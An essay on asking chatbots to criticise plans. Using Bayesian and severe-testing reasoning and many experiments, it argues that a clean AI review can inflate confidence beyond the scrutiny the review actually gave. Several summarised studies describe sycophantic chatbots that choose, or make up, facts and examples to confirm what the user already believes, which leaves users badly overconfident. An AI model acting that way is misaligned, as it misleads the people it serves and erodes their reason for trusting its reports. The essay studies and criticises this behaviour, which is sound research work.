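# AI review and the false belief that an idea has been stress-tested

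## What a review can show about an idea

AI review means asking a chatbot or another AI system to criticise a piece of work, such as a business plan, an argument or a mathematical proof. People ask for it to fix what is wrong and to learn how far they can rely on the rest. The second is harder, because a list of criticisms does not show what the reviewer missed.

Suppose a founder plans to lease refurbished laptops to small offices. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and asks it to attack the idea as hard as it can. It raises eight objections, including that repairs may take longer than she assumes, that some customers will want newer models, and that her estimate of delivery costs looks too low. She answers all eight, changes two prices and concludes that the plan is robust. Her answers probably improved the plan, but it still cannot work, because it depends on a single wholesaler whose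 contract forbids her to lease the machines out. The chatbot never saw the contract and did not raise the problem.

The Connecticut Small Business Development Center (CTSBDC) built a version of ChatGPT that questions people about their business ideas. On the page that introduces it, *Stress Test Your Business Idea*, the centre tells users that the tool can help them take the next step "with greater confidence", but warns that its responses may be incomplete or inaccurate. Users cannot work out from these two statements how much more confident they should be.

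Many founders could face that question. Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, cite a survey in which 47% of people who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share for 2023. The figure covers all uses, so it doesn't show how many founders asked for criticism. Lu and colleagues also reviewed 112 articles, some about related activities such as learning and creative work, and concluded that these tools may strengthen founders' belief in their own abilities but also make them overconfident.

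Perceived scrutiny is how likely the user thinks it is that the review would have found a serious flaw if there were one. Actual scrutiny is how well the review tests the idea, measured by the detection rate, which is the share of flawed ideas in which the review reports the flaw. If a reviewer sees a hundred plans with a fatal flaw and reports it in 64 of them, the detection rate is 0.64. Each detection rate applies to a particular kind of flaw. A chatbot might catch nearly every arithmetic error in a budget but hardly ever catch a problem in a contract that nobody showed it. The scrutiny gap is perceived scrutiny minus actual scrutiny, and it is positive when the user has too much confidence in the review.

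A reviewer could reach a perfect detection rate by condemning every idea, so we also need to measure the false alarm rate, the share of sound ideas in which the review reports a serious flaw that is not there. A clean review reports no serious flaws, though it may list minor ones. The founder's review was clean because none of the eight objections would have made the plan fail, even if she had had no answer to them.

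Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. If a founder is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the plans she calls 90% likely to have no fatal flaws will have none. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It lowers the detection rate when it leads a model to soften or omit the objection that matters.

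### Severe tests

Philosophers of science worked on the founder's problem long before chatbots. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudoscience, Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he explained the case at once with his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. It bothered Popper that Adler could have fitted any behaviour into the theory, so another success gave the theory no further support.

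Einstein's theory of gravitation had faced a test that same year that it could have failed. It implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, and astronomers could check this during an eclipse. If they had found no shift in the stars' apparent positions, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that anyone who looks for confirmations will find them for nearly every theory, and that evidence should count in a theory's favour only when it comes from a serious but unsuccessful attempt to refute it. He called such evidence corroborating.

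Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, restated the idea as the severity principle, a condition on probabilities. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data warrant a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and there is a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. The founder's plan meets the first requirement, because it came through eight objections. It fails the second, at least for the contract, because the chatbot would have returned much the same list with or without the fatal clause.

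Mayo (2018), in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance*, describes a weak and a strong form of the principle. In the weak form, a person has no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it could be false. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". In the strong form, if a test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none, the result is evidence for the claim. Anyone who wants to count a clean review in a plan's favour needs the strong form, and so needs some reason to think the reviewer is capable of finding flaws.

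Mayo's own example of such a reason involves bathroom scales. She imagines coming home from Britain to find that three scales all show a gain of at least four pounds. She has also stood on each scale holding three one-pound books, and each registered the extra three pounds. It would be an absurd coincidence if scales that respond correctly to known weights misled her only about the unknown one, so she accepts that she has gained weight. An AI reviewer could be tested in a similar way, by giving it a plan with a known error. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies similar reasoning to prediction software. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts the intended thing as a hypothesis, and proposes a test that the algorithm would very probably fail if the claim were false.

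Mayo notes that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough to make a test severe, although some readers take Popper to have meant that it is. The founder was sincere when she asked the chatbot for the harshest attack it could produce, and she may well have got it, but asking for a harsh attack could not give the chatbot the missing contract.

Her replies are also a weak point, because she herself decided they were good enough. Popper observed that a theory's admirers can always rescue it from refutation by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it afterwards. He wanted investigators to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. If the founder would have found an answer to anything the chatbot raised, the fact that she answered everything is no more informative than Adler's thousand-and-first case. She could have protected herself by writing down in advance what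 would make her give up, such as a repair rate above one laptop in five.

### The remaining risk after a clean review

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these considerations into numbers. Let p be the probability, before the review, that the plan has a fatal flaw. Let d be the detection rate for flaws of that kind and f the false alarm rate. A clean review can come about in two ways. Either the plan has a fatal flaw and the reviewer misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the plan is sound and the reviewer raises no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that a plan with a clean review has a fatal flaw is the first quantity as a share of both together:

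P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Take p = 0.4, so that of 1,000 such plans 400 have a fatal flaw and 600 are sound.

| Detection rate (d) | False alarm rate (f) | Flawed plans with a clean review | Sound plans with a clean review | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 600 | 3% |
| 0.64 | 0 | 144 | 600 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| 0.64 | 0.30 | 144 | 420 | 26% |
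| 0.30 | 0.30 | 280 | 420 | 40% |

With a detection rate of 0.25, a clean review lowers the risk from 40% to 33%, which gives a founder little reason to sign a lease. If she believes the detection rate is 0.95, she will put the risk at 3%. Her scrutiny gap is then 0.70, and she underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. She can't determine the detection rate, d, from the text of a clean review. Researchers have to measure it in trials on work whose errors they already know. A second review would lower the risk further only to the extent that it caught flaws the first one missed.

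False alarms make a clean review weaker evidence because fewer sound plans get one, so the flawed plans the reviewer missed make up a larger share of those that pass. With d at 0.64, raising the false alarm rate f from zero to 0.30 lifts the remaining risk from 19% to about 26%. When d equals f, the factors (1 − d) and (1 − f) cancel, and the formula returns p. Such a reviewer reports serious flaws equally often in good plans and bad ones, so the founder learns nothing from a clean result. The popular trick of telling a chatbot to be brutal may therefore not help. If the instruction raises d from 0.64 to 0.80 but also raises f from zero to 0.45, the risk after a clean review is about 20%, no better than before.

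The calculation should also account for founders who dispute the reviewer's findings. Suppose a reviewer catches 64% of fatal flaws (d = 0.64) and raises no false alarms, but founders explain away half of its reports. Review then stops only 32% of the flawed plans, and about 31% of the plans that pass have a fatal flaw.

Scientists reason from negative results all the time, as Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* For example, a drug that has shown no toxic effects in proper tests probably is not toxic. Logic textbooks have long warned against drawing conclusions from a failure to find something, which they call the argument from ignorance. The stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. Hahn and colleagues use the same rule, with the test's hit rate and false positive rate in the places of d and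 f, to explain why some of these arguments are good and others poor. The strength of the argument depends heavily on how complete the search was. A railway timetable lists every stop, so if Hatfield is missing from the entry for the 13:00 train, the train does not stop there. Finding no mention of a secret treaty in a newspaper archive is much weaker evidence that there was no treaty, and the absence of an objection from a chatbot's list seems closer to this case.

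A reported flaw can deserve more weight than a clean review from the same reviewer. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be sound or fatally flawed, and the reviewer reports a fatal flaw in a fraction d of flawed plans and a fraction f of sound ones. A reported flaw is then more likely to be correct than a clean review whenever d is greater than f but less than 1 − f. With d = 0.64 and f = 0.10, a plan has an 86% chance of being fatally flawed if the reviewer reports a fatal flaw, but only a 71% chance of being sound if the review is clean.

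People do adjust for the quality of a source when they can see it. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character in a short dialogue should be. Arguments from more reliable sources averaged 5.58, and those from less reliable ones 3.21. The arguments had nothing to do with AI, and the difference between sources was obvious. One dialogue, for example, contrasted a research body with passers-by interviewed in the street for television. Someone reading a chatbot's review has no comparable cue to its quality.

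Mayo would object to the use of p, because on her view severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Her example is the Higgs particle, which physicists thought probably existed well before they regarded its existence as well tested, around 2012. The formula also shows the difference. A founder who starts with p = 0.05 and gets a clean review from a reviewer with d = 0.25 and no false alarms is left with a risk of about 4%. That is close to the 3% left for a doubtful plan that survived a reviewer with d = 0.95, but this founder's risk was only 5% before the review began. Mayo (2018), in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, holds that a theory's plausibility is of little interest in itself, and that what matters is how implausible it would be for the theory to have passed its tests if it were false. A founder deciding whether to invest does still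 need to know the risk. But if she wants to know what the review contributed, she should look at d and f, which the Bayesian formula requires and which Mayo also needs because they are the test's error rates.

### Why a long list of objections does not help

The formula does not include the number of objections. A review with eighty minor objections is as weak a test for a fatal flaw as a review with eight if neither had much chance of exposing it. A longer review can be a better test, because a reviewer who works through every clause of a plan will make more remarks and probably catch more flaws. But a user can also get a longer list by asking for twenty objections instead of eight, and the extra twelve may all be about something minor, such as the website.

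It matters more which parts of the idea the objections address. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, quotes Popper's view that severe tests look for faults where our knowledge would lead us to expect them. For a business that leases machines, those places might include the supply contract, the months between paying for the machines and earning the money back, and customers who stop paying. An objection about delivery costs doesn't test any of these, however well the founder answers it.

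A swan example in Mayo's paper shows why answering objections builds support for an idea so slowly. One white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it gives very little support to the claim that 90% of swans are white, because many other percentages remain possible. Similarly, each objection the founder answers rules out one way her plan could fail but leaves the others. If the flaw in the contract is one of those, she can answer objections for a week without getting any closer to finding it.

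Users can also give a good review too little credit. Suppose the founder had shown the chatbot every document, and it caught 95% of fatal flaws with no false alarms, but she believed it caught only 25%. Her scrutiny gap would be −0.70. After a clean review she would put the risk at 33% when it was really 3%, and she might abandon a sound plan or pay a consultant to repeat the work. Discounting a warning can do more harm. With p = 0.4, d = 0.64 and f = 0.05, a plan has about a 90% chance of containing a fatal flaw if the reviewer reports one, and a founder who dismisses the report as a chatbot's usual fault-finding will go ahead anyway.

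## How AI answers and agreement raise confidence without testing the idea

The founder cannot tell from a clean review what share of flaws the AI catches, so she has to judge the review some other way. Experiments since 2024 suggest that talking to a chatbot can make people more confident even when nothing in the conversation could have exposed a mistake. Most participants wanted an answer, an example or a view on a quarrel, and very few had asked for criticism, so we should be careful in applying each result to her.

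### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. In the model, a user has seen a little evidence and assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. She picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new example, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, assuming the example is a fair sample of the world.

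If the chatbot does take its examples from the world, her beliefs move towards the truth as examples accumulate, because the true hypothesis predicts them best. A sycophantic chatbot instead takes its examples from those that her own hypothesis predicts. Write d₀ for the first evidence, d₁ for the chatbot's example and p(h | d₀) for the probability of a hypothesis h given the first evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses users might name and the examples they would then receive, the result is:

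E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Users' average belief is the same after the conversation as before it. Users name hypotheses in proportion to how much they believe them, and the chatbot produces examples to match. Each kind of example therefore appears exactly as often as the users' existing beliefs predict, and evidence that appears as often as people expected cannot shift their average belief.

Suppose 1,000 founders want to know why customers leave, and the cause is either slow repairs or high prices. The true cause is slow repairs, but each founder gives it only a 30% chance, so 300 suggest slow repairs to the chatbot and 700 suggest high prices. Every customer complaint mentions either repairs or prices. If repairs are the cause, 80% of complaints will mention repairs, but if prices are the cause, only 30% will mention repairs.

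The chatbot now shows each founder the kind of complaint her own theory predicts. The 450 founders who see a complaint about repairs (240 of the 300 and 210 of the 700) raise their belief in slow repairs to 53%. The other 550 see a complaint about prices and drop to 11%. The average across all 1,000 is still 30%. If the chatbot had picked real complaints at random, 800 founders would have seen one about repairs, and the average would have risen to about 45%.

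An individual founder doesn't see the average. If she suggests high prices as the explanation and the chatbot keeps choosing complaints to match, ten complaints will typically include seven about prices and three about repairs. She will then be more than 99% sure of the wrong explanation. This can happen even if she isn't vain or wishful, as long as she mistakes complaints that the chatbot chose to fit her theory for a fair sample.

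The exact balance depends on people naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 1,000 founders instead named high prices, the explanation they thought more likely, the average belief in the true explanation would fall to about 24%.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people from the recruitment site Prolific, using a version of Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The actual rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that the guess was confirmed, although the sequence fits both that guess and the actual rule.

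The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. Four of them compare as follows.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, no instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

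With the fifth version, which was told to praise the participant's thinking, 11.8% found the rule. People using the default chatbot did about as badly as those using the one told to confirm every guess, and the two groups' results were statistically equivalent on both measures. People given random sequences found the rule five times as often as those using the default chatbot. About seven in ten of them still missed it, but their confidence fell steeply, which suggests that most knew they had not found it.

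The chatbot that contradicted guesses was the closest thing to a critic in the experiment. Participants who used it found the rule more often than those who used the confirming chatbot, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.143). It did much more to reduce overconfidence. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. If this carries over to reviews of plans, real counterexamples could reduce a founder's unearned confidence even when they don't lead her to the flaw.

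In the random group, 16.1% of participants dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who left still felt sure, the random group's average change in confidence of −56.8 exaggerates the fall, but even if none of them had changed their confidence, the average would have been about −48. The puzzle was also abstract, and the median participant finished the study in under six minutes and had nothing at stake.

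The larger limitation here is that the chatbot supplied examples, not critiques. The same mechanism would operate in a review if the chatbot drew its objections from the user's own account of what matters. A founder who describes her business as a question of pricing and delivery might then get eight objections about pricing and delivery. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and a chatbot asked for a harsh attack might behave more like the version that contradicted people.

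### An ideal reasoner with a wrong belief about the chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two relevant facts and reports one. When it replies impartially, it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary.

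The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from zero to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because the opinion the user happened to voice first determined which way their belief moved. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

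Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, since it could still choose which true fact to report.

The word "ideal" in the title describes how the user updates her beliefs, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot selects facts impartially. The main result depends on this assumption. If it were true, her conclusions would be reasonable. In the model, the chatbot is also her only source of information.

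Chandra and colleagues then let the user know that some replies might be sycophantic and had her estimate how many from the conversation. She was deceived far less often, but the rate stayed significantly above that for an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. It declined from 60% upwards, where the flattery was easy to spot. She was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect. Real people may do worse. The press has reported on two people who kept believing their chatbot-fed delusions even after they came to suspect flattery.

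In a review, the corresponding assumption is that the listed objections are a fair sample of all those that exist. A founder who believes this will treat each objection she answers as a sign that she could answer the unlisted ones too. Even if all eight are accurate and relevant, the list could still mislead her by leaving out the contract. We cannot estimate from the simulation how often this happens, because its chatbot's answers were meant to please someone who had voiced an opinion. Pleasing someone who has asked for an attack would require something subtler, such as choosing objections that she will be able to answer.

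### Agreement that looks impartial

Users seem to regard an agreeable chatbot as impartial. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants considered a chatbot unbiased when it validated their views and highly biased when it challenged them.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, some with one instructed to question it, and some with one given no instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude to gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The second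 experiment used the same procedure with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other issues (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare).

The effects were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68, while the questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity. That fits poorly with Batista and Griffiths, whose default chatbot was as harmful as one instructed to confirm. But their study used a newer model to produce number sequences, and a chatbot's default behaviour may differ between the two tasks.

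A third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and praise separately. Some chatbots cited facts when they agreed or disagreed with the participant, and others did not. One-sided facts accounted for the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A user who is on guard against compliments may therefore overlook the influence of one-sided facts.

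The founder had asked to be challenged, and people who talked to the disagreeable chatbots became less certain. This gives some reason to expect criticism to lower confidence, at least at first. However, those participants were defending political views against a challenge they hadn't requested, and they could dismiss the challenger as biased. Someone who asks for criticism and then rebuts it could well become more confident, but the experiments did not test this.

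*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. In two of its experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute posted on Reddit, in which most readers had judged the person to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with those readers. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight turns.

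Participants rated how right they thought they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, and many called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view.

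In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply influenced them just as much. The more objective they thought the adviser was, the more a sycophantic reply convinced them that they were right. The founder might be affected in the same way, because a chatbot has no stake in her business and can easily seem neutral.

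Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, though, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap of one or two points therefore combines the confidence that agreement added with the confidence that disapproval removed. A quarrel between friends also has no hidden contract clause for a chatbot to miss. The ratings measure how convinced people were, but not whether they thought the chatbot would have noticed if they were wrong.

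### Answers that replace "I don't know"

Trusting an AI's answer is often sensible, so it is hard to tell reliance from overreliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

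In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

In one experiment, 812 people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Without AI, they got 28% of the questions right and their average confidence was 29.6. With AI, they got 10% right and their average confidence was 75.9, so confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points, up from about 2.

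Near-zero confidence ratings from people who said "I don't know" could explain only part of the lower average in the group without AI. That group declined to answer only 17% of the questions in this experiment. Even if all of those ratings had been zero, the rest would have averaged about 36, less than half the figure for people with AI.

Participants did slightly better when they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but their confidence barely changed, at 73.5. In the next experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, and those with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

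The AI was wrong by design, so these figures don't measure how often reliance on AI goes wrong in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. AI review may similarly cause people to lose reasonable doubt. The founder may have been right to be unsure whether her plan would work before she opened the chatbot, and a clean review gives her something that resembles an answer. But she knows far more about her business than most people know about a cartoon turtle, and a review that finds no fatal flaw suggests an answer less strongly than a definite statement that the turtle is green.

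People can overestimate their accuracy even when AI improves it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message for each problem before answering. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study. But they believed on average that they had got about 17 right, when the true figure was closer to 13, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*.

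Fernandes and colleagues repeated the study with 452 people, adding their own comparison group and a payment for accurate self-assessment, and found the same pattern. Participants who knew more about AI technology were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers' own account on the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT) website, adds that most people rarely sent more than one message per problem, and many pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

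This study is a better guide to an ordinary review than the film questions, because the AI's help raised test scores. The founder's plan probably improved too when she answered the eight objections. People in the study could not tell how many mistakes remained, and she has the same difficulty. However, they were estimating their own scores on problems with known answers, not how likely ChatGPT was to have caught an error in work they had already done.

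### When AI checking replaces the user's own

Too much faith in a review can also lead users to skip their own checks. If the founder thinks the chatbot has already checked her plan, she may not reread the supply contract.

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises the results. Workers who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do it or to evaluate the AI's output reported more. General trust in AI made no significant difference.

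These are people's own reports of how hard they thought, and the survey cannot show that confidence in the AI caused them to think less. On an easy task, it is reasonable both to trust the AI and to check less. But in Akgun and Toker's own survey of 891 students in the United States and Türkiye, confidence in working with the AI did not directly predict critical thinking. Students who divided the work with the tool and reworked its output were the ones who reported thinking critically, although the survey measured this with a single yes-or-no question.

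Suppose the founder would find 50% of flaws of some kind by herself, the chatbot finds 30%, and their misses are independent. If she checks as carefully as before, the two together find 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. If she relaxes and finds only 20%, together they find 44%, less than the 50% she would have found without the chatbot. Substituting the chatbot's checking for her own does harm when the share she finds herself falls below about 29%.

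If the chatbot finds 64% of such flaws, she could stop checking altogether and more of them would still be caught than when she checked alone. Replacing her checking with the AI's can lower total scrutiny only for flaws that the AI is worse at finding than she is. The contract is an extreme case because the chatbot finds none of its flaws, so any checking she gives up there is lost. One review could therefore improve scrutiny of her budget and reduce scrutiny of her contract, and she would notice only that the chatbot had reviewed the plan.

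Few experiments have examined this in people doing real reviews, but there is a large one from academic peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) covers ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference that randomly assigned reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on language models. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), the policy had almost no effect on final scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But the groups differed in the rules they were given, and reviewers did not always follow them. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy reported some use of a language model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reviewers who used one did less checking themselves.

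*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports a smaller survey that addressed this more directly. In it, 51 reviewers rated whether AI feedback had reduced their sense of accountability, and their average answer was 3.63 out of 7, close to neutral. This is only weak evidence against substitution, because people can feel fully accountable for a review and still check less.

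*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants checked AI-generated answers, some with known errors. They had either the full source document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People with the retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full document and about as well. People with the explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate, and long answers could make this worse. A model's explanation that an answer is supported is much like a clean review, and here it seems to have replaced reading the source.

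The other experiment had a better outcome. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether debt-collection cases meet a court's requirements. With its help, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Their confidence rose modestly, roughly in line with their accuracy, and the increase was not statistically significant. Reviewers could check the assistant's citations for themselves. They were also judging other people's paperwork and, unlike the founder, had no reason to hope it was sound.

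## Why a critique can look more thorough than it was

The court reviewers could look up the evidence behind each of the assistant's findings, but the founder has only the text of her review. She will probably judge how thorough it was by its length, how closely reasoned it seems and how hard the chatbot appears to have worked.

That impression can mislead her. When a review looks thorough, she thinks the plan has been examined more closely, and this makes her surer of it. Suppose the plan again has a 40% chance of a fatal flaw, and the chatbot catches 25% of such flaws and raises no false alarms. If a short review finds no fatal flaw, she guesses that it would have caught half of them, and so puts the remaining risk at 25%. If a long review finds none, she guesses that it would have caught 80%, and puts the risk at 12%. The actual risk is 33% in both cases.

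Psychologists have studied each step, but mostly in separate experiments and rarely with reviews. In experiments on the look of AI text, people have generally judged whether an answer was right, and the main experiments on certainty are older than chatbots. More relevant evidence comes from academic conferences, where participants have rated AI reviews as thorough, but those ratings don't show what made the reviews seem thorough.

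### Length and visible reasoning

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in an answer. In one experiment, 179 people read language models' answers to academic or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and others with only a sentence stating the answer and the model's confidence in it.

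People trusted answers with a short explanation more than answers with no explanation, and they trusted answers with a long explanation most. The extra text did not help them spot errors. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher in 75% to 78% of such pairs, so they contained useful information that did not reach the reader.

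Participants knew little about the academic subjects. When they overruled the model on those questions, they were right 33% of the time, and the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The founder knows her trade and can judge whether an objection about delivery costs makes sense. But she can't tell from that what the chatbot missed, and she may be guessing about it as much as the participants were.

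Visible reasoning can sway even people who know something the AI does not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, they made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again, with a small payment for every correct decision. For the last 20 candidates, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted for more than education or experience in the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

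Participants who saw only the recommendation agreed with it in 77.3% of their final decisions about these 20 candidates. Agreement was 81.3% among those who also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% among those who saw extensive reasoning. All three groups relied on the AI less than they had for the first 20 candidates, as they should have, but the groups that saw reasoning adjusted too little. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

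The founder is in a similar position. She has a contract that the chatbot never saw, and even if she remembers that, a well-argued review could lead her to give the contract too little weight. Reasoning did no such harm for the first 20 candidates, when people and AI had the same information and the AI was the better judge. It raised agreement for those candidates only from 88.7% to between 90% and 91%.

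Brief reasoning, which gave one reason, worked as well as extensive reasoning, which gave three. This seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues, but the results may be compatible if most of the effect comes from giving any reason at all. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the extensive version has nearly 180 words and the brief one has about 60, which is about as long as some of the "long" explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

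Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues could also compare lengths, because each saw a mixture, while each hiring manager saw only one length. If people notice length mainly by contrast, a founder who receives a single review may not be much impressed by how long it is. A list of twenty objections might impress her more if her last review had eight. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

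A longer explanation offers more reasons to accept an answer, whereas a longer list of objections offers more reasons to doubt the plan. A long critique could therefore raise her trust in the reviewer immediately, but her confidence in the plan would rise only after she had answered the objections or dismissed them as minor. This is an inference, because participants in both experiments read text that supported the AI's own conclusion.

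### Reasoning that informs as well as persuades

Visible reasoning is more than decoration. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five formats. One format included the full reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before it answers, and another included a summary of the trace.

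| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

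Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but their results for traces do not fit that description. People who saw a trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and nearly the same share of the wrong ones. One-sided arguments fit the description somewhat better because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points.

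According to the abstract, only the format with arguments for and against also improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet people who saw traces were right just as often overall, at 60.4%. Arguments on both sides led people to accept fewer wrong answers than traces did, but also fewer right ones. A founder who would lose her savings on a bad plan might reasonably prefer to see arguments on both sides.

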